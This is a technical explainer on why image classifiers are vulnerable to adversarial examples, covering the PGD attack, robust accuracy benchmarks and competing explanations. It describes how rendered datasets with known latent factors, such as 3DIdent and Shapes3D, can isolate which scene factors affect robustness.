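# Using synthetic image datasets with known latent factors, such as 3DIdent, to find what makes image models vulnerable to adversarial examples

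## Adversarial examples and why photographs do not reveal their cause

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. In image classification, the alteration is usually a faint pattern of brightness changes across the whole picture. People can rarely see it, but a network that labelled the original photograph "horse" may label the altered copy "truck". Researchers have known about this effect in neural networks for more than a decade and still disagree about its cause.

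One way to investigate the cause of adversarial examples is to replace photographs with computer-rendered pictures. Datasets such as 3DIdent store each picture with the numbers that produced it, including the object's position, rotation and colour and the direction of the light. 3DIdent was built to test whether networks can recover those numbers, but researchers can also use it to change one number, leave the others alone, and measure how easily a network errs.

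*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) defines an adversarial example for a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ as a changed image $x' = x + \delta$ such that $f(x') \neq f(x)$ and the size of $\delta$ is at most a small bound $\varepsilon$. Size is measured with a norm, such as the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The definition uses the bound in place of the correct label, on the assumption that such a small change cannot turn a horse into something else.

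### Projected gradient descent

Most experiments build on an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses the gradient of the loss, so the attacker needs access to the network's internals. The loss is a number that grows as the network becomes less sure of the correct class $y$. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value. The attack runs as follows.

1. Add random noise to the image, keeping every pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original.
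2. Run the network on the result and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel value that has strayed further than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update formula for an L-infinity bound:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y)\right)\right)$$

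Here $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ is the projection and "sign" keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient. Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the bound is 8 and the step is 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 103 and every step pushes it upward, it goes to 105, then 107, then stops at 108. The method is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.

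Developers also use the same procedure as a defence. In adversarial training, they attack each training image as they go and train the network to classify the attacked version correctly.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit on changes to the image. Ideally, it would count only images that no change within that limit would cause the network to misclassify, but nobody can search every possible change, since even a 32 by 32 pixel color image has 3,072 separate values. An image that the network classifies correctly under every attack tried may still be vulnerable to a stronger one, so the measured value is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

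The public leaderboard RobustBench scores defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and separately lists the lower scores that stronger attacks have since produced for several of them. One defence, built on a neural differential equation, fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when evaluators added attacks made against the network its designers had derived it from. Another, MeanSparse, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks MeanSparse as the most robust network because it counts only AutoAttack scores.

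Mathematical proof can give a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy. For one small network on the leaderboard, the proven bound is 32.24% and the AutoAttack score is 32.64%, so the true value lies between them. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity bound of 8/255, which lets an attack change each colour channel of each pixel by up to eight brightness levels. The leading network in the RobustBench table for this test classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. An ordinarily trained network in the same table scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) produced the leading network by adversarial training on 300 million synthetic images, as described in *Adversarial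 Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% under attack for a version of this network with a new final classification stage. That result does not replace the leaderboard value because it uses a different attack protocol, under which the unmodified network scores 74.1%.

### Six explanations

Salvatore and colleagues write that there is no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. Six explanations recur, and several could be true at once.

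The oldest explanation is local linearity, which Salvatore and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and colleagues. Near any given image, a network behaves much like a weighted sum of pixel values, so thousands of tiny changes, each with the right sign, add up to a large change in the output. This explanation is disputed because many-step attacks such as PGD succeed more often than a single step along the gradient. If the network were linear around the image, the extra steps should help little.

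Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the data instead. Images contain predictive but non-robust features, which are patterns that people cannot perceive but that predict the class, and a network trained for accuracy learns to rely on them. Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to tilted decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the surface in image space where the network's answer changes. They propose that it can tilt along directions in which the data barely vary until it passes close to the data.

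Other researchers explain adversarial examples by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, sampled the region of image space that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class, and estimated that it extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Photographs of a class vary in only 10 or 20 dimensions. A region that extends in so many dimensions passes close to nearly every image, including images of other classes.

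Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, favour the explanation that most images in high-dimensional data lie close to a true class boundary, where the correct answer changes. Even a slightly misplaced learned boundary then leaves errors right beside correctly classified images. Stevinson and colleagues propose a cause inside the network called superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features must then have overlapping directions, so a change aimed at one also shifts others, and an attacker can combine these side effects. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and offer it as a complement to the other explanations.

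### Why photographs cannot separate them

To compare these explanations, an experimenter would want to vary one suspected cause and hold the others fixed, but photographs rarely allow this. Pictures of ships usually show them from far away, with water and open sky, and pictures of horses usually show grass and short brown fur. Suppose an attack could make a model mistake ships for aeroplanes more easily than for horses. The blue background, the smooth metal, the lighting of open spaces and the outline of the object could each explain this, and there would be few photographs of ships on grass to help distinguish between them.

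Photographic datasets differ from one another in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference affects robustness. Across the defended networks on RobustBench, Bunzel finds a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% on CIFAR-10 and 32.12% on CIFAR-100, with the same attack bound and image size. The drop may not be due to the increase from 10 to 100 classes alone, because CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many photographs per class and finer distinctions between classes, and the two averages cover different sets of networks. The effect of resolution is also hard to isolate. ImageNet classifiers commonly take in 150,528 pixel values per image instead of 3,072, but ImageNet also has different classes and training images, and RobustBench halves the attack bound for it.

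Comparing networks on the same photographs leaves a similar ambiguity. Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the region confidently assigned to each class has fewer dimensions in the more robust networks, as few as about 250, compared with 3,060 for the ordinary network by the same measure. They take this as evidence for the geometric explanation and against non-robust features, because the whole region shrinks. But the shrinkage could also fit the non-robust features explanation, if it happens because the network no longer relies on thousands of faint patterns. Adversarial training might also produce both the smaller region and the robustness, without either causing the other. Deciding between these explanations would require a list of the patterns that predict each class, which nobody has for photographs.

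Researchers also cannot write down the distribution that photographs come from, meaning the probability of every possible picture. This is the biggest problem for the explanation based on true class boundaries. Madan and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work assumed simple data, such as points in a uniform hypercube or on concentric shells, and that its relevance to images of real objects was unclear. A formula gives the true boundary in those toy cases, but none exists for cats and dogs, so a researcher cannot measure how far a photograph lies from the boundary or tell whether a camera could have taken the altered version.

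After an attack, a photograph's original label may no longer be correct. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves relating robustness to network size and to the amount and quality of training data, and the curves level off near 90%. In a small study with human volunteers, they then estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, so some of the recorded failures are images that people would also classify differently. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem in an artificial task where a formula gives the correct class, which they could recompute after each attack. For photographs, they had to use the original label.

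### Latent factors, renderers and the image manifold

A renderer might, for example, draw a scene with one mug on a plain floor, one lamp and a fixed camera. Only three numbers vary, which are the mug's rotation angle, its hue, and the lamp's position along an arc overhead. Each is a latent factor, a variable that helps determine the image, and together they form a vector $z$. The renderer is the function $g$ that turns this vector into an image, $x = g(z)$. At 64 by 64 pixels and three colour channels, the image consists of 12,288 numbers, all computed from the 3 in $z$.

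The image manifold is the set of all images the renderer can produce. In the mug scene, it is a curved three-dimensional surface inside a space of 12,288 dimensions, so nearly every point in that space lies outside it. An off-manifold change is one that takes an image off this surface.

An experimenter can look for errors in two ways. A pixel attack, such as PGD, searches for a small change to the pixel values that causes an error, without using the renderer. The resulting image is almost always off-manifold, since no position of the mug or lamp would produce the speckled pattern that the attack adds. A scene search makes a small change to the latent factors, renders the scene again and checks whether the network misclassifies it. Every image it renders is on the manifold. The object is still the same mug, so the experimenter knows the correct class without needing a person to label the image.

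A "small" change means something different in a search over latent factors than in a search over pixels. If the lamp moves by two degrees, pixels at the edge of the mug's shadow may go from bright to dark, a change many times larger than 8/255. A pixel attack within 8/255 leaves the shadow where it was but alters thousands of pixels that moving the lamp would barely change. A network could therefore resist one search and fail under the other.

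The distinction also matters for another explanation of adversarial examples, that networks work well on the manifold but fail just outside it because they were never trained on images from there. Salvatore and colleagues object that Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold too. Testing this with photographs requires estimating where the manifold lies, whereas for rendered images the renderer defines it.

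An image can lie on the manifold and still fall outside the training distribution. If the lamp in the training scenes was always between 20 and 60 degrees, for example, an image lit from 85 degrees can be rendered but is unlike anything in the training set. Madan and colleagues therefore controlled the training distribution themselves. They drew camera and light settings uniformly from set ranges, independently of the object's class, and rendered about half a million images, 1,000 for each 3D object. When a search over scene settings found an error, they could check whether the settings that produced it fell within those ranges.

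## Choosing a dataset: what 3DIdent and similar collections contain

Rendering a new dataset, as Madan and colleagues did, gives an experimenter full control of the training distribution. Starting from a public collection that already stores the latent factors of every image takes less work. Some of these collections contain every combination of a few fixed factor values, so they include millions of pairs of images that differ in only one factor. Others, including 3DIdent, use randomly sampled values and contain almost no such pairs.

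### 3DIdent

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) introduced 3DIdent in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. Every image shows a coloured teapot above a coloured ground. A coloured spotlight sits on a half-circle over the scene and points at the teapot. They rendered the scenes in Blender, a free 3D graphics program, at 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for testing classifiers on photographs.

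Ten latent factors determine each image:

- the teapot's position along three axes (three factors)
- its rotation, given as turns about three axes (three factors)
- the hue of the teapot
- the hue of the ground
- the position of the spotlight on its half-circle
- the hue of the spotlight

Hue is a colour's place on the colour wheel, so one number sets each colour. The three position factors run from −3 to 3 and the other seven from −π/2 to π/2. Zimmermann and colleagues drew every factor uniformly and independently. Making the 250,000 training images and 25,000 separate test images took about 150 hours on one graphics card, or two seconds per image.

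"Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process" introduced 3DIdent to test identifiability, meaning that a trained encoder recovers the true latent factors up to a simple transformation. The paper studies contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels to give similar outputs for related images and different outputs for unrelated ones. It proves that such an encoder recovers the latent factors if the related pairs follow certain statistical rules. Checking this on images requires the true factors, which 3DIdent stores.

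The proof also requires that no two settings of the factors produce the same image. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore chose a teapot, which looks different from every angle, and gave the teapot, spotlight and ground different colour saturations (1.0, 0.8 and 0.6) so that the teapot stands out even when its hue matches the ground's. Both choices also help in a study of adversarial examples, because if two settings produced the same image, no network could reliably predict the correct one, and an experimenter might mistake this ambiguity for vulnerability.

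There appears to be no published study of pixel attacks on networks trained on 3DIdent. The dataset has only one kind of object, so it does not come with a classification task. An experimenter can create one by splitting a factor in two, for example by training a network to predict which half of its arc the spotlight is on. The true class boundary is then the midpoint of the arc, and the experimenter can calculate each scene's distance from it using the stored factors. Scenes very close to the midpoint would be hard for any observer to classify. Dropping the middle tenth of the range removes these scenes and leaves about 25,000 fewer training images.

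### Causal3DIdent

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, extended 3DIdent with six more objects: a hare, a dragon, a cow, an armadillo, a horse and a head. Their version, Causal3DIdent, therefore has seven classes and a ready-made classification task.

They also made some factors depend on others. The object class, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background hue are still independent and, apart from the class, uniform between −1 and 1. The object's rotation, position and hue instead follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5, cut off at −1 and 1, and the centre of each curve depends on the rest of the scene:

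- Each class has its own combination of typical rotation angles, with every angle centred on either 0.35 or −0.35.
- For every class except the teapot, the object's position along two axes depends on where the spotlight is.
- Armadillos have hues centred on 0.7 and horses on −0.7. A hare's hue centres on the average of the background and spotlight hues, so hares tend to blend in. Dragons tend to stand out.

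A network could therefore learn to classify partly by colour. For example, a hue of 0.9 is about 150 times as likely for an armadillo as for a horse. Because the published centres show which factors predict which class, researchers can use the dataset to study whether relying on such shortcuts makes a network vulnerable. But people can see hue, so a hue shortcut differs from the imperceptible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues propose.

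The dependences make it hard to study one factor alone. If horses proved easier to attack than armadillos, the cause could be their shape, their typical colour or their typical angle. To find out which, an experimenter would need to render the classes again with the factors varied independently.

### Datasets that contain every combination

The four best-known alternatives each give every factor a few fixed values and include every combination of them. The table sets them beside 3DIdent.

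| Dataset | Factors, with number of values | Images | Resolution | Sampling | Rendered or photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DIdent | 10 continuous factors | 275,000 | 224 × 224, colour | Random | Rendered |
| dSprites | Shape 3, scale 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 | 64 × 64, white shapes | Full grid | Rendered (2D) |
| Shapes3D | Floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 | 64 × 64, colour | Full grid | Rendered |
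| MPI3D | Object colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two rotation axes 40 each | 1,036,800 per version | 64 × 64, colour | Full grid | Both, in separate versions |
| SmallNORB | 50 toys, camera elevation 9, toy direction 18, lighting 6 | 48,600 pairs from two cameras | 96 × 96, greyscale | Full grid | Photographed |

dSprites is the simplest. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, drew a white square, ellipse or heart at every combination of size, angle and position. The images contain no noise, and the loading example for *dSprites* explains that the step sizes are the smallest that changed any pixels. There is no lighting, texture or depth. The full contrast between shape and background also makes the usual attack bound of 8/255 a weak test, since it lets an attack change a pixel by only about 3% of the difference between black and white.

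Each image in Shapes3D (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*) shows one object in a room with a coloured floor and wall. The images are in a fixed order, which the machine-learning library TensorFlow documents, so simple arithmetic is enough to find one-factor pairs, meaning two images that differ in exactly one factor. Orientation changes fastest and has 15 values, followed by shape with 4 and scale with 8. The same scene with the next shape is therefore 15 places further on, and with the next object hue it is 480 places further on (15 × 4 × 8). Each image forms a one-factor pair with 51 others, so the dataset has about 12 million such pairs.

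MPI3D shows a small object on a robot arm. Its makers both rendered and photographed the same grid of scenes, so an experimenter can repeat a test on real images without changing the factors. SmallNORB consists only of photographs. Its 50 toys fall into five categories, which *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) lists as four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Unlike the other three grids, it varies the lighting, but with only six settings.

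Full grids have two drawbacks. The first is that their steps are coarse. The smallest change of object hue in Shapes3D is about a tenth of the colour wheel, so an experimenter cannot use the stored images to find the smallest change that causes an error. Zimmermann and colleagues made the same criticism of Shapes3D and MPI3D when they chose random sampling for 3DIdent.

The other drawback is that a random split makes the test images very similar to the training images. If 90% of Shapes3D is used for training, each test image differs in only one factor from an average of 46 training images. A network could score well by remembering these close neighbours. Holding out whole combinations of factor values, such as every large red object, makes the test harder.

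### Why 3DIdent has almost no one-factor pairs

A training set of 250,000 images sounds large, but ten factors spread it thinly. A full grid with the same number of images would have only

$$250{,}000^{1/10} \approx 3.5$$

values per factor. Three values per factor would take 59,049 images and four would take 1,048,576. Ten values per factor would take ten billion images, or more than 600 years of rendering at the speed Zimmermann and colleagues report.

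Random sampling avoids coarse steps, but two stored images almost never share nine factors exactly, and even loose matches are rare. Two random images have a 0.0975 chance of agreeing on one factor to within 5% of its range. The chance that they agree this closely on nine chosen factors is $0.0975^9$, or about 8 in 10 billion. The training set contains about 31 billion pairs of images, so only about 25 pairs would match this closely while the tenth factor varies freely, and an experimenter could not choose which scenes they showed.

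Studies that need pairs of images therefore use the nearest match in the stored data. Zimmermann and colleagues took the factors of one image, sampled slightly different ones from a chosen distribution, and searched for the stored image closest to those new factors. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) uses the same procedure. The encoders still recovered the latent factors well, so approximate pairs are good enough for contrastive training, but not for comparing images that should differ in only one factor.

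A rough calculation shows why. Rescale every factor to run from 0 to 1. A ball of radius $r$ in ten dimensions has volume $2.55\,r^{10}$, so the distance at which a target can expect one stored neighbour satisfies

$$250{,}000 \times 2.55\,r^{10} = 1, \qquad r \approx 0.26.$$

Spread evenly over ten factors, this mismatch is about 8% of the range in each, or about 15 degrees for a rotation angle. The mismatch is larger for targets near the edge of the range, because they have neighbours on fewer sides.

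Suppose an experimenter wants to move the spotlight by 10% of its range and change nothing else. The nearest stored image would also differ in teapot position, rotation and colours, and the combined size of these unwanted changes would be about 0.25, two and a half times the intended change of 0.1. If the network's robustness differed between the two images, there would be little reason to attribute the difference to the spotlight.

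An experimenter can still use the stored images to measure a factor's average effect over many scenes, but not its effect in a particular scene. For example, they can sort the 25,000 test images by spotlight position into five groups of about 5,000 and compare robust accuracy between the groups. Because the factors are independent, the other nine will have nearly the same distribution in every group.

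Editing finished images also fails to change one factor alone. Shifting the hue of a whole picture changes the colours of the teapot, the ground and the spotlight together. Results from von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that this matters. They trained one encoder on pairs made by distorting the colours of finished images, and another on pairs that differed in the hue factors themselves. They then tried to predict the spotlight's position from each encoder's output. The predictions explained 17% of the variation in position for the first encoder and 91% for the second, probably because colour distortion also changes brightness and contrast, which depend on where the light is.

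### Rendering new images

Comparing images that differ in only one factor, at 3DIdent's level of detail, therefore requires new renderings. The rendering time is moderate. Changing each of the ten factors, one at a time, by five different amounts in 1,000 base scenes would produce 50,000 new images and take about 27 hours on the graphics card that Zimmermann and colleagues used.

The most convenient starting point is the public generator in *3DIdentBox* (Bizeul, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2023), which comes with 12 datasets of teapot scenes. Experimenters can use it to render scenes with new factor values, including values outside the original training range. The generator differs from 3DIdent in its factors and their ranges. It has nine factors instead of ten because the teapot turns about two axes. Positions run from −2 to 2, and hues cover the whole colour wheel. These scenes would be unfamiliar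 to a network trained on 3DIdent, so it is safer to render the training images and the test pairs with the same generator and the same ranges.

Everything outside the list of latent factors has to stay the same within a pair. Materials are the easiest to overlook. In the 12 datasets of image pairs from Bizeul and colleagues, the teapot is metal in the first image of each pair and rubber in the second. The images therefore differ in texture even when every listed factor is the same, so the pairs can't be used for a one-factor comparison without re-rendering. The experimenter should render both images with the same material, colour saturation and ground shape.

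The camera's position, angle, lens and resolution must also stay fixed, and any random camera movement in the rendering script must be off. In 3DIdent, the spotlight points at the teapot, so moving the teapot also turns the spotlight. To move only the teapot, an experimenter has to fix the spotlight's direction in the script, but the teapot may then leave the beam.

Changing one factor can change several parts of the image, even when the experimenter fixes every other factor. Moving the light, for example, also moves the shadow. *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) lists shadow shape, floor colour and the brightest point on the floor as effects of the object and the light. An experimenter cannot hold such an effect fixed while changing its cause, so a one-factor comparison measures the factor together with all its visible consequences.

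Random noise can also create false differences between the two images in a pair. Renderers such as Blender's Cycles estimate the brightness of each pixel by following a limited number of random light paths, which leaves a faint grain. A number called the seed determines which paths the program follows. If the seeds differ, the grain differs across the whole picture, and the experimenter may count this as part of the factor's effect. The two images should therefore share a seed, but the seed should vary between pairs so that no single pattern of grain runs through the whole experiment. Using more light paths per pixel reduces the grain but makes rendering slower.

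File compression has a similar effect. JPEG discards fine detail in blocks of pixels, so a small movement of the teapot can change the errors throughout every block it touches. The errors can reach several brightness levels, close to an attack bound of 8/255. PNG keeps every pixel value exactly. The download page for *3DIdent* (2021) lists 7.7 gigabytes of training data, or about 31 kilobytes per image, compared with 151 kilobytes uncompressed. Anyone who mixes new renderings with the stored images should check the stored files' format and save the new images in it.

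Two checks will catch most mistakes:

1. Render one scene twice with the same factors and the same seed, then subtract one image from the other. Bizeul and colleagues describe their rendering as deterministic, so the difference should be zero.
2. If the experiment combines new and stored images, take the stored factors of about a hundred images, render them again and compare the results with the originals. A difference in Blender version, material or camera will show up here. Zimmermann and colleagues used version 2.91.0.

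Zenke Lab's *TLT12* is a ready-made collection that may remove the need to render new images. It consists of sequences of 32 images at 128 by 128 pixels. In each sequence, some of the ten latent factors change steadily and the rest stay fixed. The dataset includes labels for which factors change, so an experimenter can select the sequences in which only one does. The objects come from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models, and offer much more variety than a single teapot.

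### Which dataset suits which question

The best choice depends mainly on whether the question concerns one factor, an average over scenes or the step from renderings to photographs.

| Question | Suitable dataset | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does a method work at all, before anyone spends much computing time? | dSprites | No lighting, depth or texture |
| Does changing an object's hue, size or shape alone affect robustness? | Shapes3D | Coarse steps and no lighting factor |
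| Does the direction of light affect robustness in otherwise identical scenes? | New renderings in the style of 3DIdent, or the Shadow datasets | New renderings take time, and the Shadow datasets have 20 light settings |
| Which factors go with low robustness on average? | 3DIdent as published | No one-factor pairs |
| Does a network that relies on a shortcut become easier to attack? | Causal3DIdent | Several factors depend on class at once |
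| How small a change of scene causes an error? | Any dataset with a working renderer | Each step of the search needs a new image |
| Does a result also hold for photographs of the same scenes? | MPI3D | Small images of simple objects |
| Does a result hold for photographs of new objects? | SmallNORB | Greyscale toys, few light settings |

For the question about small changes of scene, the dataset of ShapeNet objects that Madan and colleagues rendered is the closest existing example.

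Multimodal3DIdent also suits experiments that need clear-cut position labels. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes its seven object classes, three horizontal positions and three vertical positions, with continuous hues and rotations. A network could be trained to classify which of the nine positions an object occupies, with hue and rotation as nuisance factors, which change the image but not the correct answer. No object lies on the border between two positions, so no images need to be removed for ambiguous labels. The download page, *Multimodal3DIdent* (2023), links to the public generation code and lists 125,000 image-caption pairs for training.

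Hue and rotation need extra care in any of these datasets because they can be circular. On a full colour wheel, hues of 350 and 10 degrees are both close to red and differ by 20 degrees, not 340. For a factor with a full circle of length $L$, the correct distance between values $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b) = \min(|a-b|,\; L-|a-b|).$$

Measuring errors in an angle, such as hue, by simple subtraction can make a network look vulnerable when it is not. Images of an object with hues of 359 and 1 degrees look almost the same, but the numbers differ by 358. A tiny change to the pixels could move the network's output from one to the other, and the experimenter would record an enormous error. Training the network to predict the sine and cosine of the hue removes this jump.

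The circular distance applies to the datasets from Bizeul and colleagues and to the version of Causal3DIdent in *CITRIS* (2022), a study of image sequences, because the factors in both span a full circle. It may not apply to the original 3DIdent, where the hue and rotation factors run from −π/2 to π/2. If the renderer reads these values as angles, they cover only half a circle, and the two ends would be different colours or directions. The official code, *cl ica*, includes a setting for treating rotation and colour as non-periodic. Comparing images from both ends of the range is the simplest way to decide whether the circular distance applies.

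Rotation can also be ambiguous, because three angles that each span a full circle describe every orientation in at least two ways. The study that introduced *CITRIS* therefore varies only two angles, which gives each orientation a single description. Bizeul and colleagues also vary two angles.

The shape of the object can cause the same problem. In dSprites, a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so the recorded angle can't be determined from either image. A network that predicts a different angle from the recorded one for a square may still be correct. Experiments on orientation in dSprites should use only the heart, which looks different at every angle, or count all equivalent angles as correct.

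## Measuring vulnerability factor by factor and planning the comparison

Robust accuracy is a single number for a whole network, so it can't show whether an attacker can corrupt the network's estimate of an object's hue more easily than its estimate of position. A network that estimates every latent factor of a scene makes it possible to measure the vulnerability of each factor separately. Zimmermann and colleagues trained one on 3DIdent as a reference point for their contrastive encoders, and its estimates explained 98.67% of the variation in the factors of the test images. If all factors have similar errors, a typical error is about 3% of a factor's range, or 6 degrees for a rotation angle. Attacking one output at a time shows how far beyond this ordinary error a small change to the pixels can push each estimate.

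### Attacking one estimated factor

Let $f_i(x)$ be the network's estimate of factor $i$, $z_i$ the true value and $R_i$ the factor's range. The vulnerability of factor $i$ at image $x$ is the largest error that an allowed change $\delta$ can cause, as a fraction of the range:

$$V_i(x) = \frac{1}{R_i}\,\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; |f_i(x+\delta) - z_i|$$

Dividing by the range makes factors with different units comparable. In 3DIdent, an error of 0.3 is 5% of a position factor's range but almost 10% of a hue's. The result still depends on the range chosen for each dataset. In the teapot scenes of Bizeul and colleagues, where positions run only from −2 to 2, the same position error is 7.5% of the range. A comparison between datasets should therefore also give the errors before division.

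PGD can search for this maximum. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, used it to maximise the squared error of networks that output a number instead of a class. But this objective tends to push the estimate further in the direction of its initial error. If the estimate starts slightly too high, the gradient pushes it higher, even where lowering it could produce a much larger error. It is safer to run the attack twice, once to raise the estimate and once to lower it, and keep the larger error.

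There is little earlier work to build on. Nguyen and Raff tested five datasets of tabulated measurements, such as house prices and crime figures. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) calls robustness in this setting "scarcely investigated". It provides a closer precedent by attacking networks on Rotation MNIST, a set of rotated handwritten digits, with a single gradient step and an L-infinity bound of 1/255. *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors* (2022) trains models on Shapes3D and MPI3D to ignore nuisance factors and tests their adversarial robustness as a secondary aim.

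*On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) instead attacks all a network's outputs together by maximising the Euclidean length of the change in the output. This measures how unstable the network is overall, but a large change could come from one fragile factor or from small shifts in all of them.

$V_i$ includes the error that the network made before the attack. For squared errors, *$H$-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) separates this error from the attack's effect by proving that the worst error within the bound is at most the ordinary error plus a constant times the largest shift in the output. The same inequality holds for absolute errors without the constant. If a network's estimate is off by 4% of the range on the original image and by 12% under attack, the attack must have moved the estimate by between 8% and 16% of the range. Recording the shift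 itself, $|f_i(x+\delta) - f_i(x)|$, helps us avoid mistaking a factor that the network never learned well for one that is easy to attack.

Some experiments need a pass-or-fail result for each image. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) counts an attack as successful if it changes the model's output by at least a set threshold. The share of images on which every attack fails is then the counterpart of robust accuracy. This share depends heavily on the threshold, so the experimenter should fix the threshold before running the attacks.

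A contrastive encoder's outputs match the latent factors only up to a simple transformation. The experimenter therefore first fits a linear map from the outputs to the true factors, then attacks the encoder and the map as one network.

### Hues and angles

For a factor that covers a full circle, such as hue, the score is the circular distance divided by the length of the full circle. This keeps it comparable with the scores of other factors. Always guessing the middle of an ordinary range gives an average error of a quarter of the range, and any guess on a circle is off by a quarter of the circle on average, so a score of 25% means no better than guessing in both cases. The maximum scores still differ. The largest possible error on a circle is half the circle, so a hue can't score above 50%, while a position can reach 100% or more.

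The attack should push the estimated hue once in each direction around the colour wheel. After the estimate passes the hue opposite the correct one, further movement brings it closer to the correct answer, so the experimenter should keep the largest error across all steps.

If the network outputs the sine and cosine of the hue, the length of the vector they form is also worth recording. When both numbers are close to zero, a tiny change in either can change the angle by up to 180 degrees. The hue error can then be large even if the outputs hardly changed, because of how the experimenter converts them to an angle.

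### Choosing the norm, the bound and the attack strength

The choice of norm can change which factor looks most vulnerable. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) derives, for any norm, the worst change to the input of an estimator that is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Under an L2 bound of $\varepsilon$, the largest shift in the estimate is $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Under an L-infinity bound of $\varepsilon$, it is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

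In a hypothetical example, an estimator of ground hue has a weight of 0.001 on each of 10,000 pixel values, and an estimator of teapot hue has a single weight of 0.1. Both lists of weights have a Euclidean length of 0.1, so the two hues are equally vulnerable under an L2 bound. The weights sum to 10 for ground hue and 0.1 for teapot hue, so ground hue is a hundred times as vulnerable under an L-infinity bound. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show that the two kinds of attack can also behave very differently as a linear model gains input features. Reporting vulnerability under both norms would show whether the ranking of factors depends on the choice of norm.

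Resolution also affects the L2 length of a change. If an attack changes every value by 8/255, the length is 3.5 for a 64 by 64 colour image and 12.2 for a 3DIdent image. Testing several bounds is better than relying on one. With a bound of zero, the measure should equal the ordinary error. With a very large bound, almost every estimate should fail; otherwise, the attack is probably too weak.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses common attack settings, with an L-infinity bound of 8/255, 20 steps and 500 images. It presents them as suitable for consistent comparisons between models, and does not claim that they are the strongest attack. Comparing factors needs more care, because the same attack may work well on one output and poorly on another. If the search for position errors got stuck more often than the search for hue errors, position would look more robust than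 it is.

A table of cross-effects can reveal such failures without further attacks. For each attack, the experimenter records the change in all ten estimates, not only the one under attack. The attack on position should change the position estimate more than any other attack does. If an attack on hue changes it more, the position attack needs more steps or more random starts.

### Pixel effects and the true answer

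An attack on a photograph may change the correct answer as well as the network's output. Nguyen and Raff admit in a footnote that they only assume the true value stays the same, because they do not know the function that generated their data. They also argue that a network that estimates a continuous quantity should change its output somewhat when its input changes. Their defence uses the difference between the labels of neighbouring training examples to estimate how much change to allow. With rendered images, the experimenter can calculate how much the output should change.

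The calculation starts from the pixel effect of a factor, which is how far the image moves when one factor changes by a stated amount $\Delta$:

$$P_i(z, \Delta) = \|g(z + \Delta e_i) - g(z)\|$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position $i$, so only factor $i$ changes. Ground hue usually has a large pixel effect because the ground fills much of the picture. The spotlight's hue has no pixel effect if the beam misses everything in view, and no observer could then estimate it.

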